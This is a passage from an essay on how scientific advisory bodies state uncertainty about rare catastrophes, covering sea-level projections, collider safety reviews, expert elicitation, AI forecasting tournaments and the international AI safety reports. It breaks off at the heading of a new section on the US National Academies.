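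Some planners will want a probability even if the IPCC doesn't provide one, and other scientists will supply it. Horton and Grandey estimate that, with high emissions, there is a 5% chance that sea levels will rise by more than 1.9 metres by the end of the century. The IPCC's high-end figures were 1.6 and 2.3 metres, the 83rd and 95th percentiles of its low-confidence projections. A single probability is easier to use in a cost-benefit calculation, but scientists can only produce one by deciding how far to trust methods that the IPCC deliberately kept separate.

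In its 2019 report on the oceans and ice, the IPCC suggested choosing projections of sea-level rise according to how much risk a project can bear. The likely range may be enough for a beach car park, which a town can easily move. The builders of a coastal power station should also consider the extreme, low-confidence projections, because they cannot move it and a flood could be disastrous. Planners can use the extreme projections this way without having to believe them.

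Robert Kopp, who helped write the Sixth Assessment's sea-level chapter, told NASA that the chapter's approach was the most effective so far, but his 2023 review acknowledges that nobody has yet established how well it works. An earlier version of the review, *Communicating projection uncertainty and ambiguity in sea-level assessment* (2022), described research on the different approaches as "limited and not systematic". One sign that planners noticed the high-end projections is that a US government task force used the Sixth Assessment in 2022 to lower its most extreme scenario for 2100 from 2.5 metres to 2.0.

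### The collider safety reviews

Physicists reviewing the safety of particle colliders faced a different problem, because they were confident that no catastrophe would happen. Colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York in 2000, and before CERN started the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that the collisions could destroy the Earth.

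There were three main fears. A collision might shift the vacuum of space into a lower energy state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light. It might create a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might make a tiny black hole that slowly consumes the planet.

The standard argument for collider safety is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, many at much higher energies, and the Moon and stars have survived. However, cosmic rays hit the Moon at enormous speed, so anything they create would probably fly through it. A collider's beams meet head-on and could create something slow enough to stay in the Earth.

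In 1999, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz estimated the risk that strangelets from the Brookhaven collider would cause a disaster by considering cosmic rays that collide in space. Any strangelets from those collisions would slow down and end up inside newly forming stars. If they were dangerous, the stars would explode, and astronomers would see more supernovae than they do. The physicists concluded that the chance of a disaster was below 2 in a billion for each year the collider ran.

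In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

In a 2008 study for CERN, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined the risk from black holes. They concluded there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever" and did not publish a probability. Mangano did mention probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

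### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that nobody should take a calculated probability of disaster at face value, because the calculation assumes that the argument behind it is sound. The argument could rest on a mistaken theory, a model that leaves something out, or an error in arithmetic.

Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Either A is true or it is not, so the disaster can happen in two ways, and their probabilities add up:

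P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, which is the number in the report. Suppose it is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. Then:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the expected number of deaths rises from about 6.5 to about 6,500.

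Almost all of the total comes from the second term, so it would still be about one in a million if the report had given a probability of one in a trillion, or Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰. The correction matters much less for ordinary risks. For example, an estimated 10% chance of failure is still roughly right after allowing for a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed.

The chance of a flaw in the report is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The Brookhaven argument needed about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one. Scientists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo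 to release as much energy as 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released the equivalent of 15 million tons because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The IPCC also made a kind of safety argument in 2001, when it called a major loss of ice from West Antarctica very unlikely. It based this judgment on models that could not account for the glaciers' later behavior.

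### Replies to the argument

If a report that puts a risk at one in a billion is wrong, the true risk could be much higher than that but only slightly lower. The objection that an error could just as easily have overstated the risk is a good one when the figure is 50%, but not when it is this close to zero.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, since the conclusion of a flawed argument can still be true. In the example, if that probability were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total would go back to one in a billion. In the Brookhaven case, experts overlooked a real gap for years, as Ord and colleagues emphasise, but once Tegmark and Bostrom had repaired it, the estimated risk was even lower. The numerical example therefore shows that a report cannot justify a figure of one in a billion with a single argument,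 however careful the calculation, but it does not show that the risk from a collider is one in a million.

Ord and colleagues accept that they have very little idea how likely a disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed, but they think those who want to run the experiment should bear the burden of proof. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the chance of a flaw is only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think it would be overconfident to assume this without further argument, and want a group with expertise beyond physics to investigate. CERN went ahead and the collider has not destroyed anything, but this is weak evidence of safety, because the same outcome would have been almost certain even with a risk of one in a million a year.

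A safety review can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed argument by using several independent ones. This partly answers some critics' objection that allowing for flawed arguments would make every safety review worthless, since no argument is ever certain. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of a flaw and fail independently, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example, this would cut the added risk from one in a million to one in a billion. But if the arguments aren't fully independent, and half the possible flaws come from an assumption that both share, the added risk falls only to about one in two million.

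Giddings and Mangano's review was strong in this respect. They argued that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the charged ones that cosmic rays make would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If the holes were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A flaw in the theory of evaporation would not much weaken the evidence from the stars.

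Others object that the same reasoning might forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can show with complete certainty that this won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. Colliders are different because physicists had proposed specific mechanisms for a disaster. This answer is only partly satisfying, since an inventive person can propose a mechanism for almost anything. In a related problem, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", someone can justify any demand by threatening a large enough harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses the same objection for AI because the probabilities that people have claimed are far from tiny.

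The reasoning also applies to Ord and colleagues' own argument, which might be mistaken. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and that readers should accept the report's probability of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that the probability is one in a million still gives a total of about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

For future reviews, they recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently. They also suggest that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work. Another check is whether the same method correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. Gryphon could have done this for laboratory infections if the records had existed, but it is not possible for colliders, because the feared disasters have no smaller versions.

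## Collecting expert judgements and reporting disagreement

An advisory body that cannot calculate a risk can ask experts how likely they think it is. Gryphon did this informally when it interviewed laboratory staff to fill the gaps in its accident model. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities from experts and combine them. According to *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, elicitation treats each expert's uncertainty as data, whereas committees try to remove uncertainty by pressing their members to agree.

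### The steps of an elicitation

In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used such a procedure to estimate how much Greenland and Antarctica will add to sea level. They first wrote questions about quantities that someone could eventually measure. One question was how many millimetres run-off from Greenland would contribute by 2100 if the world warmed by 5°C. Fixing the warming meant that ice specialists did not also have to guess at future emissions.

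Each expert answered with three numbers: a low value that they thought the true value had a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it was equally likely to be above or below, and a high value that it had a 5% chance of exceeding.

Experts usually discuss the wording of the questions before they answer. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the experts rewrote several of the questions. Misunderstandings still happen, as when two of the 22 ice specialists misread a definition or a baseline and the researchers had to discard the affected answers.

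The experts then receive training, because few scientists are used to stating a 5th percentile. Next, they answer test questions from their own field whose answers only the organisers know. For example, one question in an earlier ice-sheet elicitation was how much ice Iceland's glaciers had gained or lost in 2009–10. The test measures how well the experts judge the limits of their own knowledge, which even distinguished scientists may do poorly.

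Each expert answers in private, so nobody has to contradict a senior colleague. The ice specialists took six to eight hours. On the second day they saw a provisional combined result and could revise their answers, but few did.

Finally, the organisers should combine the answers by averaging the experts' probability distributions, not their percentiles. Suppose one expert is sure that the sea will rise by 0–10 centimetres and another is sure it will rise by 90–100. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 45–55 centimetres, which both consider impossible. Averaging the distributions keeps both ranges, each with a probability of one half.

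### Cooke's performance weights

The simplest average gives every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on the ice-sheet study, developed an alternative in the 1980s that gives more weight to experts who do well on the test questions.

Cooke's method scores statistical accuracy first. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄ and the shares that actually occurred s₁ to s₄. With N test questions, the analyst calculates

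2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and uses the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to convert the result into a P-value. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

Suppose there are 16 test questions. An expert whose four intervals contain 1, 7, 7 and 1 of the true answers gets a P-value of about 0.99. An expert whose intervals contain four each gets about 0.001, because half the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them.

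The analyst then scores informativeness, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the accuracy and informativeness scores, but anyone whose P-value is below a cut-off gets no weight. With a cut-off, experts can expect the highest weight in the long run only if they report what they believe. In practice, accuracy affects the weights far more than informativeness does. Among the ice specialists, accuracy scores varied over seven orders of magnitude and informativeness scores by only a factor of three.

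Researchers test performance weighting by using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check the combined answers. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) report in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* that such a test across 62 studies favoured performance weights. But *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* compared 112 overlapping sets of answers about food-borne disease and found that equal weights tended to be more statistically accurate, while performance weights gave narrower and so more informative ranges. A body that mainly fears missing an extreme outcome may reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights give.

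Performance weights can also let a few experts largely determine a panel's verdict. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants estimated patients' chances of dying, and two surgical residents received 93% of the weight. They may well have been the best judges on the panel, but a minister would find it hard to defend a policy based mainly on their estimates.

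A more basic limitation is that the checks use only test questions. Someone who judges recent Icelandic data well may have no special insight into Antarctica in 2100, and nobody can find out until then.

### What the ice specialists thought

The researchers held two workshops in early 2018, with 13 experts in Washington and nine near London. The experts estimated snowfall, run-off and ice discharge into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, under two levels of warming and at four dates. Eight experts, six from the American workshop and two from the European one, scored above the cut-off of 0.01 and received weight. The cut-off with the best combined score would have left only two experts, so the researchers chose a lower one to keep more of both panels.

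The researchers then added projections for warming seawater, smaller glaciers and water stored on land to get the total rise.

| Rise by 2100, compared with 2000 | Median | Middle two-thirds | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets, 2°C of warming | 26 cm | 12–53 cm | 81 cm |
| Ice sheets, 5°C of warming | 51 cm | 22–112 cm | 178 cm |
| Total, 2°C of warming | 69 cm | 49–98 cm | 126 cm |
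| Total, 5°C of warming | 111 cm | 79–174 cm | 238 cm |

In 2013 the IPCC's likely range for the ice sheets under very high emissions had been only 6–35 centimetres.

The experts also estimated how likely the processes were to reach extremes together. For example, they estimated the chance that run-off would exceed its 95th percentile if discharge from Greenland exceeded its own. That chance would be 5% if the two were unrelated, but strong warming could drive both. Allowing for such links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

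The choice of weights can change the combined estimate considerably. In a trial that used nine experts' answers for 3°C of warming, equal weights gave a median ice-sheet contribution to sea-level rise of 58 centimetres, while performance weights gave 31. The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, since three percentiles do not determine the probabilities above the highest one. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet* found that Antarctic projections depended considerably on how analysts filled in the rest of the distribution, especially at the extremes.

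Experts were less certain in 2018 than a similar panel had been in 2012. Bamber and colleagues attribute this partly to research on new processes, such as the collapse of ice cliffs. Responding to new evidence was reasonable, but the experts' judgements were therefore not independent of the 2016 ice-cliff study, whose lead author, Rob DeConto, was one of them. The same experts might give lower figures today because of later modelling of Thwaites Glacier.

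The researchers also published a disagreement that does not show in the combined numbers. Seven experts mainly blamed natural variability for West Antarctica's accelerating ice loss, seven put more weight on outside causes such as warming, and eight weighted the two equally. For Greenland, 18 of the 22 mostly or entirely blamed outside causes. A funding agency could use these counts to see where more observations would help.

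### Two camps and one average

Combining expert estimates works best when they differ only moderately. If half of a panel puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and the other half at 50%, two common methods give numbers that nobody on the panel believes. The plain average is about 25%. The other method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p). The odds here are 1/999 and 1, and the square root of their product is about 0.032, which corresponds to a probability of about 3%.

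The two methods also treat very small probabilities differently. If the sceptics said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the plain average would still be about 25%, but the geometric method would give 0.1%. The median is no safer, because it can depend on a single panel member. If six members of an 11-person panel say one in a thousand and the other five say 50%, the median is 0.1%, but replacing one sceptic with someone from the other camp raises it to 50%.

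An official who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right, and who has to decide today, should still use the average, 25%. But the average alone doesn't show whether the panel is split, which affects the value of gathering more evidence. If everyone on the panel had independently said 25%, there might be little more to learn soon. With two camps, evidence that showed which was right would move the figure almost to 0.1% or 50%, so it could be worth paying a lot for that evidence.

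The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The plain average of these figures is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. The institute asked the participants to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds, rather than settling for either average.

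### What consensus leaves out

A committee that has to agree on a text can also hide disagreement, even if it never averages any numbers. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that governments now needed a full exploration of uncertainty from the IPCC more than they needed consensus. Their main example was the ice loss left out of the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range. Oppenheimer explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Climate Scientist Questions Consensus Process* that people who have to agree tend to leave out whatever they dispute, which may include the biggest changes.

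The article, as excerpted in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, also gave an older example. From 1974, scientists used models of reactions between gases to project damage to the ozone layer. Most researchers had dismissed reactions on the surfaces of particles, and assessments played down the chance that these mattered. In 1985 scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, which the neglected reactions turned out to explain.

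The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) criticised a habit he called "scientific reticence". He accepted that caution has merits in science, but warned that too much of it could "lock in future disasters" when ice sheets are at stake.

A letter to *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several of Oppenheimer's statements about the IPCC misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led it to understate the risk. The IPCC had, after all, printed a warning about the missing ice. Critics also picked the ice sheets and the ozone hole because something went wrong, so these cases show how consensus can hide a danger but not how often it does.

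In 2010 the Princeton physicist Robert Socolow examined how the IPCC's 2007 assessment had described climate sensitivity. The assessment gave a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C and said that higher values could not be excluded. If the remaining probability was split evenly above and below that range, the chance of a higher value was up to 17%. When Socolow asked why the IPCC had not said so, he learned that the vague wording was acceptable both to authors who considered such values very unlikely and to authors who thought nobody could estimate the upper end.

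Socolow then examined 11 published probability distributions for climate sensitivity. Five gave a 3% to 9% chance of a value above 4.5°C, four gave 22% to 28%, and the other two gave 14% and 48%. In a 2011 article, he urged the IPCC to tell readers when its authors were divided like this, give each group's probability, explain the reasons for the division, and describe what research could resolve it. The IPCC followed this advice only to a small extent in its next assessment, where it declined to give a best estimate of climate sensitivity and explained in a footnote that the lines of evidence disagreed.

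His proposal would have taken little effort in this case because the competing estimates were already published. It would be harder to apply where authors hold private opinions they have never had to defend.

There is also a good case for consensus. *Scientific Consensus-seeking* by Hulme describes the belief that science has authority because it leads different people to the same conclusion from the same evidence. If a body publishes its disagreements, opponents of action can quote the minority, and officials can choose whichever view suits them. Discussion also catches mistakes. An outlying estimate may come from someone who misread the question, as happened with the ice specialists, and an average would include it.

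Experts given the same evidence may not reach the same conclusion. Hulme cites a 2018 experiment in which similarly qualified groups reached quite different ones. He also reports the argument that courts and parliaments keep their authority without unanimity. An advisory body could keep most of the benefits of consensus if its members discussed the evidence together, agreed on what they could, and published their remaining disagreements. The IPCC's rules allow minority reports on its summaries, but governments and authors rarely use this option.

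### Line-by-line approval

Governments must also agree on the text of an IPCC summary. Delegates spend about a week going through it sentence by sentence, with the authors on the podium. De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that when some delegates object, the chair can send the dispute to a smaller meeting. If that fails, the summary can record the disagreement in a footnote, but delegates do not like to see their country named there. They can also agree to delete the passage.

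Governments generally cannot change a statement against the authors' wishes without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism. This gives scientists some protection against false statements, but less against omissions. In 2014 governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, and the authors saved it by threatening to resign.

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts and final versions of eight summaries. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. In the summary it examined most closely, scientists had made 598 of the 886 revisions before the meeting began, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. But politically sensitive material often shrank. In the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, a section on international cooperation went from 677 words to 233, and graphs that grouped countries' emissions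 by region or income disappeared.

Three members of the team had worked on that assessment, including Chris Field, who called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* The team's counts are still useful because they show that most revisions were harmless and that the deletions were made where governments had the most at stake.

At the 2023 meeting, Saudi Arabia also tried to remove the word "adverse" from a reference to the effects of climate change, but failed, according to Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting*. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Saudi Arabia did keep out a line Finland wanted, which named fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change.

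In return, governments that have approved a summary find it harder to dispute the science in later negotiations. They don't always feel bound by their approval, though. When the United States approved the 2018 summary on 1.5°C of warming, it had the minutes record that it was not endorsing all the findings.

### Surveys and tournaments on AI

Forecasts of AI mostly come from surveys and tournaments, which don't require participants to agree. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, a mix of subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts, exchanged arguments in stages, and had incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved others' forecasts. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction,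 according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

By September 2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On AI, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists these probabilities for what actually happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
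|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups had expected slower progress, but they overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. So forecasters do not always underestimate new technology.

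Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May. The survey used a strict definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI): a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The survey also included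 questions about software tasks, with length measured by how long the tasks take a human expert.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Year this happens, if it does | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |

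All the figures are medians, and the 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. An expert who gave both median answers would therefore put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The median expert put the 75% point at 2065, on the same condition, so the overall chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

AI almost reached one of the shorter-term forecasts within weeks. When the survey opened, the longest software task AI could complete was 1.5 hours. Before it closed, METR, a group that tests AI systems, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was close to the median forecasts for the end of the year, which was still more than seven months away.

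Forecasters also disagree widely, which the medians do not show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between people, and the other half to each person's own uncertainty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for a hard programming benchmark were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030.

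Even professional forecasters can misinterpret survey answers. The panel's first survey asked what percentage of panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…* (2025) pointed out the mistake. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report, as a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledges.

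### Probabilities without past cases

As forecasters reasonably argue, an official who funds or ignores a precaution is already acting on some view of the odds, and stating that view as a number lets others criticize it. If the 2022 participants had only said that rapid progress in AI was "unlikely", nobody could have shown how far off they were. Scoring also showed that a group's median forecast is more accurate than most of its members' forecasts, which is a reason to ask many people and not just the most famous one.

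Sceptics answer that a good record of forecasting benchmark results is little evidence of an ability to forecast catastrophes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They regard the estimates as guesses expressed as numbers, because there are no similar past events to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk.

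The tournament's results support them on an important point, because the institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. So the accuracy scores don't show whether to believe the people who say 20% or those who say 0.12%. Cooke's weights would not solve this, because they also depend on test questions with known answers.

Waiting will not settle the disagreement quickly. If a 20% risk of catastrophe is spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, the chance of getting through the first ten years safely is about 97%, compared with almost 100% if the risk is 0.12%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence for the sceptics' view, and a catastrophe would come too late to be useful as evidence. The institute's search for questions that the two camps answer differently, and that can be resolved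 by 2030, is therefore more promising than another survey of the probability of catastrophe by 2100.

For now, such a number is best read as a record of what a particular group believes. An official can learn from it that informed people take a danger seriously, and how much they disagree, but averaging more opinions does not add evidence that none of the experts had. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability deserve more trust because researchers can check them along the way, but these forecasts still change quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier in 2026.

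AI systems can now make such forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. An advisory body could use AI systems as a cheap second opinion on questions that resolve soon, but these systems have no record on existential catastrophes either.

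## How official assessments of AI express uncertainty now

Governments now have two international reports on what scientists know about advanced AI. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. A United Nations panel published the other, its first assessment, in July 2026. Both reports assess a technology that was changing while they were being written.

### The International AI Safety Report

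World leaders called for a shared scientific assessment of AI at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired the assessment since then. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), published in May, warned that research on general-purpose AI was "not yet settled science". The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January. Its 96 contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

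A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and outside specialists commented on early drafts. Nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed the whole text, as did senior researchers, civil society groups and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers considered the comments but had full discretion over the content. They made no policy recommendations.

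Governments therefore nominate some of the reviewers but, unlike with an IPCC summary, do not approve the wording. This makes it harder for a government to delete an awkward passage, but also makes the result easier to ignore. According to the report's disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government.

A new Safety Report appears about once a year, far more often than an IPCC assessment. This was still too slow, so in October 2025 the team began publishing short updates between editions. Bengio (2025) explained in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that important changes can happen within months, "sometimes weeks". A second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed in November. The 2026 edition came out in February and covers evidence published before December 2025.

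### "Likely" without a scale

The introduction to the 2026 edition does not define words such as "likely", and the report uses that word for very different kinds of claim. It says safeguards "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents", which is close to certain, since such incidents have already happened. It also uses the word for a forecast that AI will automate a wide range of mental work, and for an estimate of the share of people in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America who now use AI. An IPCC author would have had to decide in each case whether the evidence supported a probability, and which one.

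Some phrases are even vaguer. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. "Could not rule out" could describe a chance of one in three or one in 10,000.

The Safety Report does include some probabilities, but they come from forecasters. In a pilot study by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median apparently rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The Safety Report does not say which estimate is more convincing.

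The International AI Safety Report gives no probability for "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. It says that some experts consider this implausible while others think it could end in human extinction, and that they disagree because they have different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Robert Socolow asked the IPCC for this kind of account of expert disagreement, but he also wanted each group's probability. An official who reads that opinion "varies greatly" cannot tell whether the sceptics think the chance is one in 20 or one in a million.

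The assessment is better at showing what is not known. Most of its chapters on capabilities and risks list evidence gaps, such as the lack of data on how far AI speeds up its own development. A funding agency could use these lists to choose what to study next.

### Four paths to 2030

For the future of AI as a whole, Bengio and colleagues used scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

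| Path | AI systems in 2030 | What could lead there | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Fast at many tasks that take people hours, but unreliable and in need of close support | Larger training runs stop paying off, or investment falls | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can carry out some longer tasks | Shortages of data, energy or chips | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
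| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | More computing power and better algorithms | Computer chips over five decades |
| Progress accelerates | As good as people or better at mental work | Breakthroughs, with AI doing more of the research | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

The range is wide partly because differences in yearly growth compound. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that developers need two to six times less computing power each year to reach the same performance. After four years, the saving would be 16-fold at the low end and about 1,300-fold at the high end. How long investors will keep paying for larger data centres is also unknown.

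The chapter's opening summary puts the possible growth in computing power for the largest models at 125-fold by 2030, while the main text puts it at roughly 3,000-fold if the current trend continues. The chapter doesn't explain the difference, but the two figures probably start from different dates, since growth of five times a year produces the first in three years and the second in five.

The authors call all four paths plausible but give no probability for any of them. A government can use the scenarios to check whether a policy would fail badly in any of them. But a reader who sees four paths side by side may assume that each has a 25% chance. The authors could have noted that the forecasters' figures of 20% and 8% are for something close to the fourth path.

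### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. More than 2,600 people applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 to three-year terms. The members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel must report every year to a UN meeting on AI governance and can publish briefs on particular subjects in between. According to the UN, nobody there reviews or approves the panel's findings.

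The panel had little time to write the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It first met in March 2026 and finished the report within three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It plans to consult outside experts more widely for later reports.

The panel describes the content as "a broad consensus among its members" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". Their mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement, and they do this fairly well for economics, where forecasts range from almost no effect on productivity to a tenfold rise in output. But they do not identify any statement that a member disputed, though 40 people from different fields and countries must have disputed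 some.

The panel defines no confidence or likelihood terms and gives no probability of a catastrophe. It warns, for example, that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which would be true at almost any probability above zero.

The most useful passage for judging confidence is a list of subjects on which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". It covers:

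- whether gains on individual tasks will raise productivity across the economy
- the effects on jobs
- how far AI helps non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons
- energy, water and other environmental costs
- the full effects of the AI supply chain
- whether laws and voluntary rules work in practice
- the effects on individuals, culture and society

The list omits loss of control and the speed of future progress, though experts disagree sharply about both. The panel offers the list only as examples, but an official could easily conclude that the science on the omitted subjects is more settled.

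The panel also predicts three stages of AI development but gives no dates for them. In the short term it expects reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, to become mainstream, and early AI agents to handle real tasks. In the medium term it expects networks of agents and AI that can reason about cause and effect. In the long term it expects "self-organizing and self-improving agents" and exponential acceleration. Without dates, nobody can score these forecasts, and the first stage was already out of date when the panel published it. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had described reasoning systems as mainstream and reported that companies were deploying agents.

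The General Assembly's resolution limits the panel to the "non-military domain", and the panel reads this as also excluding chemical and biological misuse where armed forces are involved. It can therefore assess the risk of a terrorist group using an AI model to design a pathogen, but not the risk of an army doing the same, so governments will need other sources on military risks.

### The US National Academies on AI and biology

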